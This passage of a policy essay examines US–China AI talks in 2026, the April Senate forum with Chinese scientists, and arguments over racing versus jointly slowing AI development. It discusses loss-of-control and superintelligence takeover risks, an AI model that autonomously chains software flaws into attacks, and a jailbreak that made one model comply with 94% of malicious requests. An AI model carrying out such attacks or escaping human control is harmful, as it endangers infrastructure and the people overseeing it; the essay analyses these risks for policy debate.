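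Donald Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026, the first visit by a US president in nine years, and agreed with Xi to open government talks on AI. Fudan University (2026) credited the meeting with making AI part of a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* was less positive about the summit as a whole and noted that the summit's new trade board seemed to leave AI and advanced chips "outside the room".

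*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first round of talks had taken place by late September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. When Xi visited Washington that month, the two governments made the dialogue official, promised another exchange by November and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's State Council the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump dislikes the term "AI", and his administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American name doesn't mean that the talks are about the systems Zeng wants to prohibit.

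On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange is close to the joint evaluation methods that scientists have proposed. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

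Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules for AI, and Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the next day that they had agreed on one thing, that no major military operation should start without a human involved.

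This goes beyond the nuclear pledge of 2024, but Udinmwen (2026) noted on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how it would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves a machine's plan without having time to understand it, which Zeng warned the Security Council about in 2023. In separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, states spent much of 2025 working on what "context-appropriate human control and judgment" should mean, according to the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. Neither country could easily check whether a person or a machine had made a decision inside the other's command system.

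By early December 2026, the talks had produced an incident channel with no published procedures and a military pledge with no way to verify it. It was unclear whether the session promised for November had taken place separately from the summit. Neither government had agreed to limit the training of powerful models or to slow down. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent saw no conflict between the pledge and the competition. AsiaOne reported that he said American labs had to keep their lead because that lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

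## The Senate forum of April 2026 and the case for staying ahead of China

Bessent had taken much the same view in April, when Senator Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese scientists, Zeng and Xue Lan, to discuss AI at a forum in the US Capitol. They joined by video from China on April 29, 2026, while the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher David Krueger of the University of Montreal sat with Sanders. The newsletter Pekingnology published a transcript in *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*.

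### What the scientists told Sanders

Sanders asked whether experts who warn of human extinction are exaggerating. None of the four guests thought so. Krueger put the risk above 50% if governments do nothing, and Tegmark well above 20% if development stays unregulated. Zeng gave no number but said that nobody yet has scientific evidence that superintelligence can be kept safe, or a practical way to do it. He added that today's AI could also cause a catastrophe if people keep believing that it understands them.

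According to Zeng, humans could lose control by handing decisions to AI, or by failing to notice when they need to step in. The faster AI systems work, the harder it is to notice in time.

He also explained why he thinks a completely safe AI may be impossible. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped for a complete and consistent foundation for mathematics, with a procedure for deciding whether any statement can be proved. Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that this couldn't be done, and Zeng infers that it may be impossible to prove an AI system 100% safe. But Gödel's and Turing's results only rule out a general method for judging the safety of every possible program. Engineers have proved important properties of particular programs, including the core of an operating system. The bigger obstacle is probably that nobody can define "safe" precisely enough to prove it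 of a superintelligence. Zeng's advice to make AI as safe as possible before making it more powerful doesn't depend on the mathematics.

Krueger expects a superintelligence to treat humans roughly as humans have treated the species they wiped out. Zeng politely disagreed. He thinks scientists might one day design a "super altruistic" AI that cares about weaker beings, and he told Sanders, "I'm not saying we shouldn't have powerful AI." He objected to how developers design it now. He also said that scientists had agreed on enough statements and that the world needed measures that are "technically feasible and societally plausible". He proposed no new measures but repeated that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

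Zeng didn't mention a US–China race. Xue did, and called it an "inaccurate narrative" because a disruptive innovation could change which countries lead. He said the real contest is a global one to build the best model that is also safe and reliable. This objection is weak, because a race with more competitors is still a race, and Xue conceded that many of the leading companies are American or Chinese. His better point was that the two countries could compete in other areas and still work together on safety, because "if one country is not safe, all of us are not safe", a premise that Zeng's argument also depends on.

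Tegmark attacked the race most sharply, arguing that whoever builds superintelligence first merely "gets the honor of being the ones that lose control of earth". Once security officials understand this, he said, Washington and Beijing will both want to prevent it, since neither government wants to be overthrown. He compared this to Reagan and Gorbachev, who didn't trust each other but knew that neither wanted a nuclear war. But everyone knew what a nuclear weapon would do, whereas a government that thinks it has a fair chance of controlling superintelligence could still take the risk of building it.

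### The reaction in Washington

Much of the criticism came before the forum began. In a post quoted by Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*, Bessent objected to "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Rick Crawford, the Republican chair of the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security on Fox Business, according to Particle News' *House Intel chair calls Sanders a national security threat*.

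The investor Marc Andreessen called China's involvement "concerning", as Stoll reported in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fox News that he respected Sanders's concerns about AI but found them overstated. He said Americans shouldn't discuss them in partnership with "foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party".

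A *Washington Post* editorial titled "Bernie Sanders's AI cooperation fantasy is dangerous" said that Zeng and Xue had argued for involving the United Nations in creating guardrails. In the transcript, neither proposed a new role for the UN. Xue listed UN bodies among efforts he called fragmented, and Zeng mentioned having briefed the Security Council.

Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). In March he had proposed a federal ban on building or upgrading AI data centers until Congress passes wider rules. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, called the idea "idiocy" that would give China an edge. The ban would restrain only the United States, whereas Zeng argues for restraint by every country, so objections to the ban don't necessarily apply to Zeng's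 position.

### Whether Zeng can speak freely

Several critics attacked the guests themselves. Fox News stressed their ties to China's science ministry. Representative Pat Harrigan complained that Sanders was giving China a say in American policy just after Beijing blocked Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI startup Manus. A more serious version of the objection is that Zeng holds official posts and can't speak against his government, so his appeal may serve Chinese interests whether or not he means it to.

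The part about what Zeng can say is largely right. Chinese experts can advise only within limits the state sets, as Wang (2026) explains in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*. When Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, warned that a planned national online identity system would extend state control, the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account. If Zeng privately thought Beijing was being reckless, he would have good reason not to say so in public, so his silence is poor evidence that he approves.

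At the forum he asked nothing of Beijing by name. The only Chinese policy he discussed was a new set of rules on human-like chatbots, which he praised. But the policies he supports would restrict China too. The prohibition on superintelligence that he signed in 2025 makes no exception for Chinese developers. Fox News itself cited his comments to *TIME* that China, like the rest of the world, needs mandatory safety and ethics frameworks. In *People's Daily*, he warned Chinese readers against an arms race, and his own institute's benchmark ranked an American company's models safest. Someone who only wanted to slow the Americans down would be unlikely to do all this, although none of it criticizes a particular decision by the Chinese government.

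Zeng's position matters most when Americans would have to take his word on what Beijing intends or how careful Chinese developers are. It has no bearing on whether anyone knows how to control a superintelligence. Tegmark and Krueger, who don't answer to Beijing, say that nobody does.

Slowing down would help China if only the United States did it. If both countries stopped at the same time and could check on each other, the United States would keep whatever lead it had. An American who distrusts Zeng can insist on those conditions without rejecting his argument. Wang warns that Beijing's idea of "AI safety" includes ideological control and the security of the regime, so American negotiators need to be clear about what they are agreeing to. She still considers some cooperation necessary.

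### What a Chinese lead could do

The rest of the national-security case does not depend on who Zeng is. Its most alarming claim is that a Chinese lead could become permanent. Crawford made the same argument about an American lead in July 2025, in the House Intelligence Committee's *The global AI race is moving much faster than many think* (2025). He said that companies may soon build AI that improves itself, and that the United States must do so first because such AI could bring an "enduring advantage". Officials began to expect this kind of "fast takeoff" after ChatGPT, and it would give China a lasting lead just as easily if China built such AI first.

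Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published two weeks after the forum, gives a more concrete example. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected partners, can autonomously find software flaws and combine them into attacks. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure. The company also argues that it would be worse for China to lead than for a democracy, because authoritarian governments have always needed many people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI could do that work for them. In Xinjiang, Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data on a large scale.

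This argument does not depend on the race framing. Anthropic says the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and instead describes an ongoing contest for advantage.

The commentator Bauschard (2026) replies in *The Race to What?* that believers in AI dominance rarely explain how a slightly better model would defeat a country's factories, energy supply and alliances. He also asks why they assume the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh all of those.

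His question is harder for Crawford than for Anthropic. Crawford wants to be first to reach AI that improves itself, which is one of the most likely ways for humans to lose control, and Zeng thinks nobody is ready for that step. Mythos Preview is different because its developer can test it and decide who uses it. A Chinese lead in tools of that kind would be dangerous even if nobody ever built a superintelligence. Someone can therefore agree with Zeng about superintelligence and still want the United States to lead in AI that people can control. This is hard in practice because companies increasingly keep their lead by using AI to speed up AI research, which also brings superintelligence closer.

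### Whether a lead makes AI safer

Supporters of the national-security case also argue that leading is good for safety. They say the country with the best AI will set the rules because, as the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can't and won't stop AI development, and that's good* puts it, rules "tend to follow power, not precede it". Anthropic adds that a close contest pushes companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments afraid to regulate. It wants the United States and its allies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and thinks safety talks with China would go best from that position.

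It also argues that Chinese companies are less careful about safety. In 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers published any safety test results. A US government center found that R1-0528, a DeepSeek model from May 2025, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often publish their models' weights, which lets anyone remove the safeguards.

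If a lead makes racing much safer, racing is the better choice in the two-country game for whichever country is ahead. This is the best argument against Zeng, because it accepts that careless racing is dangerous and offers another way to avoid that danger.

But a lead gives the leader time for safety only if the leader uses it for safety. American companies are racing each other as well as China, and Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, judges that the fiercest pressure on them comes from one another. A two-year lead over China would not stop one American company from rushing out a model because another was about to release a better one. It is also unclear what rules the United States would set, since Trump opposed global rules for AI in November.

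An American lead would not make Chinese models safe either. A careless company that is two years behind can build the same dangerous system two years later. If the harm would reach everyone, the United States needs Chinese developers to become more careful, no matter how far ahead it is. The 94% figure is a reason both to stay ahead of China and to share safety methods with it.

### Whether China would slow down too

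The most common objection to slowing down is that China would not reciprocate, as the Washington Examiner flatly says. Jack Butler, in a *Wall Street Journal* column reprinted in Power Line's *From Burlington to Beijing* (2026), points out that the Soviet Union often broke its agreements and argues that only American force made it comply.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, wrote in September 2026 that if he stopped working, other companies would build the same models anyway, so "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". Zhang (2026), who translated the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, also quotes him as especially unwilling to let Anthropic control the most advanced AI. Liu was writing about companies and his own career, not government policy. But he reasons the same way as Americans who say they can't stop because of China, and he plainly wishes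 nobody were racing.

All this counts strongly against slowing down alone, but Zeng isn't asking for that. Krueger told the forum that the American government had never gone to Beijing and seriously proposed stopping together. The two governments have begun talks since then, but neither is known to have made such an offer.

How much the United States would risk by slowing down depends partly on how far ahead it is. In May 2026, Anthropic cited estimates that put the best American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Tsinghua CISS, a think tank at Xue's university, reports that Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 shocked Silicon Valley by showing how close Chinese models had come. The gap in computing power is much wider. Anthropic cites an analysis of chipmakers' plans that found China's Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

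Neither figure measures the American lead precisely. Anthropic calls the estimates of the model gap "necessarily uncertain". Chinese companies also seem to be moving toward keeping their best models private, which makes the gap harder to judge. The 4% figure compares two chipmakers, not the two countries' total computing power.

Supporters of the national-security case can argue that a lead of several months is far too small to give away, and that the 4% shows where the United States could widen it. Anthropic says Chinese companies have stayed close through talent, gaps in the export controls, and distillation (training a model on a better model's answers). It wants Washington to close those gaps and stop distillation.

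Zeng's supporters can point out that after more than three years of export controls, even Anthropic could be confident of a lead of only several months. Zeng told the Security Council that making superintelligence safe might take decades, so even the 24-month lead Anthropic hopes for could be far too short. His supporters can also argue that China has so much less computing power that it is unlikely to get far ahead while the United States pauses to negotiate.

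Distillation strengthens this last argument. If Chinese companies keep up partly by copying American models, their progress would probably slow if American companies slowed down. They might still catch up, but pulling ahead would be harder without better models to copy. To the extent that Anthropic is right about copying, China would be less likely to simply race on.

### Amodei's position between the two

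Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of both arguments. In January 2026, as the Trump administration moved to let Nvidia sell more advanced chips to China, he said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his September call for a slowdown, he also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power in data centers abroad, as Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

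If the chip controls hold China back, American companies can slow down without losing their lead. Amodei wants to use part of that lead for safety, which answers the complaint that the leader never does. The controls would also help Anthropic commercially by holding back its Chinese competitors. That commercial interest doesn't make the plan wrong, just as Zeng's posts don't make his argument wrong.

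Amodei agrees with Zeng that AI is advancing faster than anyone can make it safe. But his plan needs much less from China, because it relies on denying China chips, while Zeng's relies on winning its agreement. If the American lead is only several months, American companies couldn't slow down by much before China caught up, unless chip controls first lengthened that lead. Tighter controls are also likely to make Beijing less willing to cooperate.

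China's commerce ministry objected to the essay within two days, and Chinese state media called the proposal a strategy of containment. Trump, by contrast, called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). He had already told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were warning about "things that won't happen", and that winning would help deal with the risks (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He said there could be some guardrails but didn't specify them.
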